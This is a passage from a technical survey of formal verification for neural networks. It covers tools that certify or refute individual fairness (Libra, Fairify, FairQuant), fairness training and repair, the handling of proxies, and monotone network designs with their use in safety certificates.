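The verifier has proved the model fair for 75% of the income range and unfair for 12.5%, with 12.5% undecided. Each further round halves the undecided part. In the limit, the unfair part consists of the incomes from 0.5 up to two thirds, which is one sixth of the range.

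We can also work backwards from the decisions. The lender approves incomes of at least 0.5 when s = 0 and at least two thirds when s = 1. If we ignore s, the lender approves some applicants at every income from 0.5 up and refuses some at every income below two thirds. The two ranges overlap between 0.5 and two thirds, where the decision depends on s.

### How the verifiers divide the work

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, built a verifier called Libra on this backward method. The method is too slow on its own because it has to follow every combination of active and inactive neurons. Libra therefore first divides the inputs into boxes with a quick forward pass, without splitting the protected attribute. A box is ready once at most U of its neurons could be either active or inactive, or once all its inputs lead to the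 same decision. Libra splits boxes that are not ready, down to a minimum width L, and sets aside any that are still not ready at that width. It then groups the remaining boxes by which neurons are fixed and runs the slower backward analysis on the groups in parallel.

Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has four hidden neurons and makes credit decisions based on the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, Libra proves that age does not affect the decision for amounts up to 0.54 but does for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75. It sets aside amounts above 0.75. A user with more computing time can raise U or lower L and resume from there.

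Fairify, from Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, fixes its boxes in advance by cutting every attribute with a wide range into pieces of limited size. In each box it then does the following:

1. It bounds every neuron and removes those that are always inactive in that box. Where the bounds are inconclusive, it asks a solver about the neuron on its own.
2. It gives the solver two copies of the reduced network and asks for a violating pair, with a limit of 100 seconds.
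3. If the solver runs out of time, it also removes neurons that never fired on 1,000 random inputs and whose values look small, and tries once more.

The first two steps are sound, but the third is not, because a neuron that stayed inactive on 1,000 inputs may fire on the next one. A proof that uses the third step therefore holds only for the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead of the original. But the reductions differ from box to box, so a lender would have to run each applicant through the network reduced for that applicant's box.

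*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) works like the lending table. It bounds the output for each value of the protected attribute, and if the box is undecided, it halves the range of one of the other attributes. It chooses that attribute by a rule like ReluDiff's, but based on the attribute's effect on the output instead of on a difference. After 15 halvings, it also tests up to ten random people in each undecided box. If it finds a violating pair, it stops splitting that box and leaves it undecided. Otherwise, it stops after 20 halvings.

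Because FairQuant bounds the versions separately, it can certify a box only if everyone in it gets the same decision, a weakness that Kim and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a lender ignores s and approves all incomes of at least 0.5. The model is fair, but any interval with 0.5 in its interior contains both approvals and refusals, so FairQuant can't certify it. When incomes can take any value, the certified share may never reach 100%, even for a network that ignores the protected attribute. Tracking the difference between the two versions would avoid the problem, since here the difference is always zero. Fairify also avoids it, because its solver looks for an actual pair.

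According to Kim and colleagues, Libra needs several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons. They also describe two other verifiers. DeepGemini (2023) builds on Marabou and outperforms Libra, but its developers tested it only on networks with up to about 250 hidden neurons. CertiFair (2023) certifies a different definition of fairness, which allows small differences in the unprotected attributes.

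### None of 25 networks certified

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks that others had trained, 16 of them from the data-science site Kaggle. The networks use the German Credit and Adult data or a Portuguese bank's records of which clients accepted a savings offer. A solver without Fairify's reductions returned a verdict on only one of the 25 in 30 hours.

Zhang and Sun report that Fairify refuted 19 of the 25, left 6 undecided and certified none. That matches Biswas and Rajan's results for a limit of 30 minutes per network. But Biswas and Rajan then gave the remaining six an hour each, with smaller boxes, and Fairify found violating pairs for three more. The final count is therefore 22 refuted, 3 undecided and none certified. (For one of the three, a network called AC12, all the violating pairs may come from step 3, in which case they might not be violations in the original network.)

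Zhang and Sun conclude that trained networks tend to be harder to verify than untrained ones. A simpler explanation is that the trained networks are unfair, so no verifier can prove them fair. Zhang and Sun also misread the results for a network called AC7, writing that Fairify took 178 minutes to check 21 boxes and "falsified" 15 of them. In the original table, 178 is the average number of seconds per box, and the 15 boxes are those in which Fairify proved that no violating pair exists.

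FairQuant later found violating pairs for all 25 networks, including the three that Fairify had left undecided. However, Kim and colleagues used age as the protected attribute for German Credit and gender for Adult, whereas Biswas and Rajan's published table lists sex and race. Kim and colleagues also used self-composition, merging two copies of a network into one and giving the result to α,β-CROWN, which found counterexamples within seconds. Self-composition seems to be enough to show that a trained network isn't perfectly fair.

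Since the answer to the yes-or-no question is nearly always "unfair", it is more useful to know how much of the domain is affected. Kim and colleagues compared the shares that the two tools could certify within 30 minutes, adding seven networks of their own for the COMPAS data on reoffending:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant |
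|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% |
| German Credit | age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% |
| Adult | gender | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% |
| COMPAS | race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% |

FairQuant finished most networks in under 40 seconds and took at most 8 minutes. Its advantage over Fairify is clearest when violations are rare but spread across the domain. On one German Credit network, Fairify found a violating pair in 194 of its 201 boxes and certified only 3% of the domain. FairQuant certified 58% by splitting the domain further.

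The Adult shares are lower partly because FairQuant can make only 20 halvings across 12 unprotected attributes, an average of fewer than two per attribute.

### Why the 10,000-neuron result is easy

FairQuant settled the entire COMPAS domain for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, but this may be because the domain is small. It seems to contain only 625 pairs. For the seven networks, FairQuant found between 11 and 17 violating pairs and classed between 1.76% and 2.72% of the domain as unfair. In every case the percentage is the number of violating pairs divided by 625. The two pairs that Fairify found on the smallest network also come to 0.32%, which is 2 divided by 625.

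The COMPAS domain seems to contain only 625 combinations of unprotected attributes. With race coded as white or non-white, one could check them all without a verifier by running the network 1,250 times. By comparison, Kim and colleagues put the German Credit domain at more than 435 trillion people. Among domains too big to enumerate, the largest network for which FairQuant certified much of the domain is therefore one of the Bank networks, with 300 hidden neurons.

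### What share of people a certificate covers

FairQuant computes its percentages as if every combination of attributes were equally likely. If the lending model's real applicants have incomes spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, the share affected is five twelfths, or 42%, instead of one sixth. Urban and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both point out that one can weight the boxes by how common they are, but this requires a good estimate of the population.

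Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give figures that show how much this matters. They took trained networks from the Fairify and FairQuant benchmarks and counted how often changing the protected attribute changes the decision, first for 100,000 random inputs and then for the people in the dataset:

| Dataset and attribute | Random inputs | People in the dataset |
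|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| COMPAS, age | 10.9% | 44.9% |
| Adult, gender | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Bank, age | 6.7% | 1.1% |

A COMPAS network that looks 97% fair over the input domain treats about one in eleven real defendants differently because of race. For the Bank data, the domain-wide figure instead understates how fair the network is to real people. Many random inputs describe people who don't exist. For example, one of Fairify's violating pairs consists of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

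The undecided share is also a poor estimate of unfairness. On the Bank, German Credit and Adult networks, FairQuant found up to 71,012 violating pairs in a single network but never classed any region as unfair throughout. It stops splitting a box as soon as sampling finds a violating pair, so it rarely reaches a region where every pair is a violation. For one Adult network, it left 9.3% of the domain undecided. Ma and colleagues found violations for only 0.65% of random inputs to what is very probably the same network, since its accuracy is also 85.24%. The undecided share is a guaranteed upper limit on unfairness, but here it is about 14 times the estimate from sampling.

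### Guarantees from training

Several groups have tried to build the guarantee into training, since verification alone doesn't make a network fairer. Ruoss and colleagues (2020) split the network into an encoder, which turns each person's data into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which makes a decision from that list. They train the encoder to give similar people nearby lists, and the classifier to give nearby lists the same decision. If a verifier shows that everyone similar to a given person has a list within a distance δ of that person's list, and that the classifier makes the same decision for every list within that distance, then all of these people get the same decision.

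That argument applies to one person at a time, and either check can fail. Zhang and Sun tested the method on data about law students, where only 51% of the test set got the same prediction after a change of gender, compared with 26% under ordinary training. On their five other datasets, the figure was 99% or more.

Zhang and Sun claim a stronger guarantee for their own method, covering every possible input. They start from a network with tiny random weights and use Fairify to prove it fair. During training they apply randomised response, a technique from survey research. The network receives each person's true protected attribute with probability p, and otherwise a different value chosen at random. They argue that for the right p, each update keeps a fair network fair.

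But their theorem shows only that the network after one update "is expected to be individually fair". The change can average zero without being zero every time. For example, a single neuron might have the score wx + vs, where s is coded as −1 or 1 and both weights start at 0. The network is fair at first because it gives everyone a score of 0. The gradient for v is proportional to s, so it averages zero only if p − (1 − p) = 0, which means p = ½. Each person in a training batch then raises or lowers v by the same amount, with equal probability. In a batch of 64, the size Zhang and Sun use, these changes cancel only if 32 go each way, which happens about 10% of the time. Otherwise, the first update gives the protected attribute some weight.

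The weight is only about 0.0006 at their learning rate. But any applicant whose score is that close to the threshold will get a decision that depends on s, so the exact property no longer holds for the whole domain. Zhang and Sun bound the probability of a large deviation, which would be unnecessary if there were none.

Their experiments don't fill this gap. Fairify certified all six starting networks, but these were barely useful. Their accuracy on Adult was 75%, about the same as always predicting the lower income. Zhang and Sun checked the trained networks only on the test data. Changing the protected attribute never changed a prediction there, which is a good result, but a small remaining weight on s would seldom change a prediction among a few thousand people. The obvious next step would be to run Fairify on the trained networks too.

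Zhang and Sun compared their method with that of Ruoss and colleagues and two others. Benussi and colleagues (2022) limit how much the output can change over the whole domain, without requiring the decision to stay the same. Wicker and colleagues (2023) guarantee fairness for populations whose distribution is close to that of the data. The table shows what each method actually guarantees and how much accuracy it costs compared with ordinary training, in percentage points averaged over nine combinations of dataset and attribute:

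| Method | Guarantee | Covers every possible input? | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | same decision for everyone similar to a certified person | no | 0.9 |
| Benussi and colleagues | limited change in the output | yes, but decisions may differ | 5.6 |
| Wicker and colleagues | fairness for populations like the data | no | 4.7 |
| Zhang and Sun | fairness on average after an update | claimed but not proved | 0.7 |

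The loss of accuracy was larger than average on COMPAS. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8% with Zhang and Sun's method, to 66.4% with Ruoss and colleagues' method, and to about 55% with the other two.

### Repairing a trained network

Ma and colleagues' tool, ProF, changes an already trained network. It takes 100 people from the training data, along with every version of each person that has a different protected attribute. First it bounds the values that these versions produce just before the final layer, and adjusts the earlier layers to bring the bounds closer together. Then it looks for the smallest change to the final layer that puts all versions of each person on the same side of the threshold. A solver chooses which side that should be, making one yes-or-no choice per person.

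Loose bounds make the repair change the network more than it needs to. In Ma and colleagues' example, two neurons with values h₁ and h₂ feed an output of 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and fairness requires that the output never be negative. Each neuron can reach 14, so bounding them separately allows a total of 28, and the solver has to cut both weights from 0.1 to about 0.036. But the neurons depend on the same inputs and can't both reach 14 at once, so the true maximum of their total is 16. ProF keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs, which lowers the bound on the total to 19.6 and allows weights of about 0.051.

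Before the repair, an average of 9 of the 100 people were treated unfairly, and afterwards provably none were. The proof covers only those 100 people and their other versions, plus people close to them if the user allows a tolerance. For everyone else, the evidence comes from testing. The average share of people whose decision depends on a protected attribute fell from 10.6% to 0.4% in the full datasets and from 4.8% to 0.3% for random inputs. The best earlier repair method removed only about 72% of the unfairness. The unfair decisions that remain on random inputs prove that most of the repaired networks are still not fair over the whole domain.

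The repairs took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. On German Credit, ProF removed all the unfairness that testing could detect, but accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.7%. Always predicting "good risk" would be right for about 70% of applicants, so a network that gives nearly everyone the same answer could also produce these results.

### Deleting the protected attribute

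Withholding s from the network is a much simpler way to get a guarantee for the whole domain, because changing s then can't change the decision. Without retraining the network, a lender can feed it s = 0 for every applicant, which in the lending model means approving everyone with an income of at least 0.5. The exact property then holds for every input, with no verifier and no rounding problems. Neither Zhang and Sun nor Ma and colleagues include withholding s among the methods they compare, so their results don't show whether the more elaborate methods are worth the effort.

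The usual reply is that deletion doesn't remove discrimination, because other inputs, called proxies, can carry the same information. Urban and colleagues give as examples a postcode that indicates race and a first name that indicates gender.

Suppose the lender deletes s, but the network also receives a postcode z, which is 0 or 1 and matches s for 90% of people in each group. Training could then lead to the same formula as before with z in place of s. If incomes in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the approval rates are as follows:

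| | s = 0 | s = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses s | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| Network uses z instead | 48.3% | 35% | 13.3 points |

Deletion has removed only a fifth of the gap, even though the new network satisfies exact individual fairness. This is an objection to the property as much as to deletion, because a certificate from Fairify or FairQuant for a network that receives s wouldn't rule out the use of z either.

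Urban and colleagues have two other objections to deletion. One is that the training data may contain few women, which would make the network less accurate for them. An exact fairness certificate doesn't address that problem either, because it doesn't measure accuracy.

Their other, stronger objection is that the lender sometimes has a legitimate reason to use the attribute, for instance to limit large loans to people above a certain age. The lender then can't delete the attribute, but a verifier can still prove that age makes no difference for smaller loans or younger applicants. This is probably the best use for these tools, along with checking where a network that someone else built relies on a protected attribute.

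### What the other definitions recover

A verifier can treat the proxy as protected. Libra accepts any choice of sensitive inputs, including a postcode, and Fairify can treat two people as similar even if their marital status differs. In the example, either tool could show that z changes the decision for incomes from 0.5 up to two thirds. But someone has to know which inputs are proxies. The requirement also forbids every use of the postcode, including legitimate ones such as assessing the value of a house. Deleting the postcode would again satisfy the requirement, but deleting every input that correlates with s may leave too little to predict from.

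A property with a tolerance on the other attributes is harder to satisfy by deleting attributes. If incomes may differ by 0.01, a lender who ignores both s and z still violates the property near the approval threshold. This violation is the boundary problem of global robustness and has little to do with discrimination. A tolerance exposes a proxy only if it is wide enough to include people with different values of that proxy. Biswas and Rajan tested two sets of queries that each relaxed one additional attribute. Fairify reached a verdict within an hour on 21 of the 25 networks for one set and 22 for the other. All of these verdicts were refutations, as expected from a stricter requirement.

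The Lipschitz condition can limit the postcode's effect without forbidding it. Suppose a regulator decides that two people with equal incomes and different postcodes are 0.1 apart, and that scores may differ by at most the distance between people. The postcode may then shift a score by at most 0.1. At an income of 0.5, the example network gives scores of 1 and 0.5, so it fails, whether or not it receives s. If the regulator's distances are right, the condition restricts proxies according to how much they change the score, including combinations of inputs that nobody has identified as a proxy.

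The causal version deals with proxies most directly, because it changes everything that the protected attribute influences. Suppose an unobserved factor n determines whether a person's postcode matches their group, with z = s if n = 0 and z = 1 − s if n = 1. Changing s while keeping n fixed then always changes z. Counterfactual fairness therefore compares (x, z) with (x, 1 − z), and the network violates it at every income from 0.5 up to two thirds, the same range as for the original network that used s. A verifier could check this with the usual two copies, linked through x. If the causal model left out the arrow from s to z, the same check would find no violation.

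### Equal treatment and group outcomes

A certificate of individual fairness implies nothing about how often each group gets a loan. For example, a lender might approve exactly those applicants whose income is at least 0.5. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 0 to 0.8 in the other, the lender approves 50% of the first group and 37.5% of the second. Applicants with the same income get the same decision whatever their group, but the difference in incomes between the groups, which may itself come from discrimination, leads to different approval rates.

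Equal group outcomes don't imply individual fairness. Suppose both groups have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the lender approves the poorer half of one group and the richer half of the other. Both approval rates are 50%, but changing an applicant's group but not their income always reverses the decision. Biswas and Rajan say they verify individual fairness instead of comparing groups because this kind of unfairness can cancel out in group rates.

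A certified share also does not show which group loses out where the network is unfair. In the lending model, it is always the applicants with s = 1, but the share would be the same if the unfair cases favoured each group equally often. FairQuant uses its bounds to test separately for "first version approved, second refused" and the reverse, but then adds both to a single total. Keeping two totals would take no extra computation and would let an auditor see whether the violations mostly harm one group.

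## Proving monotonicity and building it in

A verifier can try every value of a protected attribute, but it can't do the same for an income or a debt, which can take infinitely many values. It can instead check monotonicity through the network's slope. On a box-shaped domain, where each input ranges over its own interval, the output is monotonic in the chosen input exactly when its slope in that direction is never negative. This replaces a condition on pairs of runs with a condition on single inputs, so the verifier needs one copy of the network instead of two. Designers can also choose a structure that makes negative slopes impossible, so nobody has to verify the trained network.

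### From pairs of inputs to slopes

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) states that a differentiable function f is monotone in input i exactly when its partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is at least 0 throughout the box. A ReLU network has no derivative at some inputs where a neuron's sum is exactly 0, so it needs a slightly different argument. It is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces, each on a convex region. The claim is that f is monotone in xᵢ exactly when no piece has a negative slope in xᵢ.

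If some piece has slope −c, raising xᵢ by a small amount t from an input inside that piece lowers the output by ct. The original input and the raised one are therefore a violating pair.

Conversely, suppose no piece has a negative slope in xᵢ, and take two inputs that differ only in xᵢ. The segment between them lies in the box. Because f is continuous, each piece's formula also holds on its boundary, and the pieces with their boundaries cover the box. The segment therefore splits into finitely many stretches, each contained in one piece or its boundary. The output cannot decrease along any stretch as xᵢ increases, and it cannot jump between stretches, so it is at least as high at the input with the larger xᵢ as at the other.

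The argument works only if the line stays inside the domain. If the allowed incomes were 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1, the score could rise within each range and still be lower at 0.6 than at 0.4.

In the lending model, f(x, s) = ReLU(2x − s) + ReLU(x + s − 1), the slope in income is 2z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are 1 if the corresponding neuron is on and 0 if it is off. This slope is never negative, so the score never falls as income rises. The signs of the weights are enough to prove this, because the slope is a sum over the active paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Both paths from income have positive products, 2 and 1. A negative product does not rule out monotonicity, though. The network ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) has a path with product −1, but it never decreases, since its slope is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x.

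The slope in s is z₂ − z₁, which can be −1, 0 or 1. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, an applicant with an income of 0.25 would score 0.5 at s = 0, 0 at s = 0.75 and 0.25 at s = 1. Comparing only the two ends would suggest that the score falls with s, and would miss the rise after 0.75. But if s has just two values, only the ends matter, and the score at s = 1 is never above the score at s = 0. For discrete inputs, such as a number of convictions, non-negative slopes therefore prove monotonicity, but a negative slope does not disprove it.

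### A certificate from mixed-integer programming

Liu and colleagues turned the slope criterion into a verifier. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ), the slope in input i is

Σ aₖ wₖᵢ zₖ,

where zₖ is 1 if neuron k is on and 0 if it is off. The verifier looks for the input with the smallest slope. To tie each zₖ to the input, it computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the neuron's sum and requires

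l(1 − zₖ) ≤ wₖ·x + bₖ ≤ u zₖ.

A positive sum forces zₖ = 1 and a negative sum forces zₖ = 0. Everything is linear except that each zₖ must be a whole number, so commercial solvers can handle this as a mixed-integer linear program. If the minimum is at least 0, the network is monotone, so the solver can stop once it proves a lower bound of 0.

When a sum is exactly 0, the constraints allow either value of zₖ, which can cause a false alarm, although Liu and colleagues treat the program as exact. For example, the network ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is always 0, yet at x = 0.5 the solver may switch on only the second neuron and report a slope of −1. A certificate is still sound, and such coincidences should be rare among trained weights.

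In deeper networks, a path contributes to the slope only if all its neurons are on, so the slope contains products of the z's, which makes the problem harder. Liu and colleagues first consider giving each path its own variable, but three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 8,000 paths, too many for their solver. (Computing the slope backwards one layer at a time would need only one product per neuron.) They instead split the network into two-layer blocks and prove each block monotone, which is enough because a chain of monotone functions is monotone. This condition is stricter than necessary, since two decreasing blocks in a row also give an increasing network.

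A network trained in the usual way would seldom pass, so they add a penalty for negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs in each training step. If the trained network fails verification, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. They also wanted a small margin, because networks trained without one always ended up with a minimum slope slightly below 0. (The printed penalty, max(b, −slope)², has the opposite effect, because it stops pushing once the slope is above −b. The formula max(0, b − slope)² would give the margin.)

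Verification took less than four seconds for networks with 100 neurons in the first layer. The task was not trivial, since in one certified network 42,972 of 100,000 paths had negative products. Liu and colleagues also show why plots are a poor substitute for verification. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the network's risk score rose with each of the four relevant inputs when they varied that input alone, but it also rose when they lowered several of the inputs together.

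Their networks were slightly more accurate than six other monotone methods on four datasets. On the chest X-ray data, however, they retrained the part of the network that processes images, while the lattice and boosted-tree methods had to use fixed image features. With fixed features, their networks' accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 64.3% to 65.4% for the competitors they list.

### Correcting predictions with counterexamples

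In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) keep the two-run formulation and use a solver to search for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. On a small network that predicts cars' fuel consumption, finding the worst pair for a single input took 48 minutes.

Their tool, COMET, avoids that search by correcting each prediction as someone requests it. For an input x, it returns the highest output among all inputs that are no higher than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the others:

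fᵘ(x) = max f(x′) over all such x′.

This upper envelope is monotone whatever f is, because raising x only adds candidates to the maximum. The lower envelope is the minimum over all inputs at least as high as x. Computing either envelope takes one solver query per prediction, and the query is easier than a search for pairs because one of the two inputs is already known. With several monotone features, the solver has to search over all of them jointly, because taking the worst case for each feature separately can produce an envelope that is not monotone.

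Suppose we required that the lending score never fall as s increases, treating s as continuous. At an income of 0.25, the upper envelope would be 0.5 for every s. The lower envelope would be 0 up to s = 0.75 and then climb to 0.25. Both satisfy the requirement, but they differ by 0.5 at s = 0.5. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

The corrections have little effect on accuracy. Under ordinary training, up to half of the data points in the fuel-consumption data, and up to 98% in another dataset, had a counterexample to monotonicity. Yet the mean squared error on fuel consumption was 9.33 before correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it. Correction delays each prediction by a few seconds, and by more for larger networks, which a mortgage lender could accept but which is too slow for a search engine.

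COMET can also retrain the network on its counterexamples. In each round, it finds the worst violations relative to each training point and adds them to the training data. For classification, COMET labels them with the training point's label, and for regression, with the average of the predictions involved. Retraining removed an average of 62% of the counterexamples on the test data, so a guarantee still requires the envelope. Together, retraining and the envelope cut the error on Boston house prices from 14.4 to 11.1 when the predicted price had to fall as the crime rate rose.

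### Networks that cannot violate the requirement

Checking an arbitrary ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, so Wurm considers it reasonable to build the property in by restricting the network's form. The oldest such restriction is to allow only non-negative weights. If every input to a neuron stays the same or rises, so does its weighted sum, and so does its output if the activation function never decreases. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives the proof by induction over the layers. An input whose effect need not be monotone can have first-layer weights of either sign, as s does in the lending model.

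With ReLUs, this rule allows only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. The network therefore cannot represent a score that levels off, like min(x, 0.5). To allow this, designers turned to S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid. However, the slopes of these activations are close to 0 over most of their range, which slows training, and the network's output cannot grow beyond a fixed limit.

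Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, found that making all the weights non-positive solves the problem. Two sign changes cancel, so an even number of layers still gives a monotone network, but the function can now bend both upward and downward. For example, min(x, 0.5), which bends downward, equals 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x), where both weights are −1. They prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function. In their construction, the first layer separates data points with planes, and the next two combine the planes into regions where the function reaches at least a given height. The last layer adds up the non-negative steps between heights.

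They also describe a layer that needs no restriction on the weights:

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and σ is the activation function. Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a rising term. An earlier design by Runje and Shankaranarayana keeps non-negative weights and divides each layer's neurons among ReLU, its mirror image −ReLU(−z) and a bounded function. Sartor and colleagues show that the bounded function is unnecessary.

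Joseph Sill's min-max networks, from the late 1990s, divide a set of increasing linear functions into groups, take the minimum within each group, and then take the maximum over the groups. Both operations preserve order, so the network is monotone. With enough linear functions, it can approximate any continuous monotone function. Its weak point is training, because each input selects a single linear function and only that function is adjusted.

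Lattice networks store output values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. With two inputs between 0 and 1 and corner values θ₀₀, θ₁₀, θ₀₁ and θ₁₁, the slope in the first input x at height y is

(1 − y)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + y(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

The slope is never negative exactly when both differences between corner values are at least 0, so training only has to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A fine enough grid can approximate any continuous monotone function, but even a grid with two values per input has 2ᵈ corners for d inputs, or 8,192 for the 13 inputs of COMPAS. Practical systems therefore combine many small lattices.

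Nolte, Kitouni and Williams start with a network g whose slope in each input stays between −λ and λ, and add λxᵢ for each monotone input. The total slope in each monotone input is then at least −λ + λ = 0. For example, the lending score f has a slope in s of at least −1, so f + s never decreases as s increases. At an income of 0.25, it goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1.25 for s = 0, 0.75 and 1. The method can represent monotone functions with slopes up to 2λ if g can represent every function within its slope limit. According to Sartor and colleagues, that depends on very specific activation functions.

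In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) apply the idea to networks that learn a separate curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Each curve is a spline, a smooth chain of polynomials, and it rises if its coefficients increase in order. They compute each coefficient as the previous one plus eʷ, where the parameter w can take any value. Because eʷ is always positive, every setting of the parameters gives a rising curve, and ordinary training still works.

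The table combines results from Sartor and colleagues and from Krasnov and colleagues. It gives root mean squared error for blog comments and mean squared error for fuel consumption.

| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan default, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Blog comments, error | Fuel consumption, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified after training (2020) | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | 0.159 | – |
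| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.3 |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.1 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 0.161 | 13.3 |
| Mixed activations (2023) | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.4 |
| Limited slope plus linear term (2023) | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 0.160 | 7.6 |
| Unrestricted weights (2025) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.3 |
| Monotone splines (2026) | 69.6% | 65.5% | 90% | 0.154 | 6.7 |

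Most of these differences are too small to matter. On COMPAS, the five best methods lie within 0.4 percentage points, which is about five people in the test set of 1,235 that Liu and colleagues used. The older lattice and min-max networks lag behind on fuel consumption. The min-max networks' problem seems to be training rather than structure, because a 2024 version with smooth minimums and maximums reaches 69.5% on COMPAS in Krasnov and colleagues' comparison.

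The plain sigmoid network with non-negative weights also weakens the case for verifying monotonicity after training. It matches or beats Liu and colleagues' verified network on all three datasets where the table has both. Liu and colleagues measured only 67.3% accuracy on COMPAS for non-negative weights, but they gave that network the same structure as their own, apparently including the ReLUs that make it convex.

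### What two corners determine

If a network is monotone in every input, its lowest output over a box is at the lower corner and its highest is at the upper corner. Running the network on those two corners therefore gives the exact output range, without the slack that verifiers usually add at each neuron.

The lending model is monotone only in income, so we need the two corners for each value of s. To prove that the score never exceeds 2, it is enough to compute f(1, 0) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 2. Monotonicity also makes it easier to find the incomes where the decision depends on s. Because the score never falls as income rises, each group has a single approval threshold, and halving the income range 20 times locates it to within a millionth. With more inputs, each such search finds the threshold for only one setting of the other inputs.

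Most useful functions rise in some places and fall in others. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, therefore build a network as the difference g − h of two monotone networks. Over a box with lower corner a and upper corner b,

g(a) − h(b) ≤ g(x) − h(x) ≤ g(b) − h(a).

Two runs of each part give a guaranteed range, but no longer an exact one. At an income of 0.25, with s treated as continuous, the lending score is ReLU(0.5 − s) + ReLU(s − 0.75). If g is the second term and h is the negative of the first, the formula gives a range of 0 to 0.75, whereas the true range is 0 to 0.5.

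The width of the bounds depends on the choice of g and h. For example, adding s to both leaves the score unchanged but widens the bounds to −1 and 1.75. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is always at least the function's total variation, the sum of its rises and falls along a rising path through the box. Here the score falls by 0.5 and rises by 0.25, so the narrowest possible width is 0.75. For a function that goes up and down many times, even the best choice of g and h gives bounds that are far too loose.

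During training, Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the range around each training input to the loss, so the network learns a good split into g and h. The resulting widths were within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum. On deep networks the ranges were tighter than those of CROWN, a standard method based on linear bounds, and 5.1% wider than those of its more precise variant α-CROWN, while taking orders of magnitude less time to compute. They describe the accuracy as high, but the structure does reduce it. On a simple one-input function with a four-layer network, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.02% to 1.05%, and on a pendulum it roughly doubled. These are small tasks, so it's unclear how the approach would do on a large network.

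### Safety certificates for monotone systems

The corner property also helps with systems that change over time. Such a system is monotone if a higher state and a higher disturbance always lead to a higher next state. Traffic is a typical example, since more cars on the road now usually means more cars a minute later.

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that proves a system never reaches an unsafe state. B is at most some limit δ at every starting state and above δ at every unsafe state, and no step of the system takes B from δ or less to above δ. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) prove that a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, provided that every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe.

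One can then check the last condition on whole cells of states. For a cell from a to b, it is enough that B ≤ δ at the state that follows b under the largest disturbance, because no state in the cell can lead to a higher value of B. If B(a) > δ, the cell needs no check. For example, suppose a queue halves at each step and up to 2 people then join it. It starts with at most 4 people, and 10 or more is unsafe. Let B be the length of the queue, with δ = 5 and cells of width 1. The six cells that begin at 5 or below have upper ends 1 to 6, which lead to at most 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. None of these exceeds δ, so six evaluations prove that the queue never exceeds 5.

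Alavi and colleagues learn B with a monotone neural network and query a simulator at the corners, so they need no equations for the system. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. A full grid with two cells per variable would have 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ cells, so certifying the oscillators depends on dividing the states far more selectively. They prove that, under assumptions about how the states are divided, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of variables.

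The guarantee also assumes that the system is monotone, which corner queries cannot confirm. For example, if one road's traffic lights react to congestion elsewhere, more cars in one place could mean fewer in another. An earlier paper by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, relaxes the assumption by requiring only the parts of the system to be monotone. If the known connections between the parts satisfy a certain condition, the parts' certificates can be combined into one for the whole system.

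### Monotone scores in credit and search

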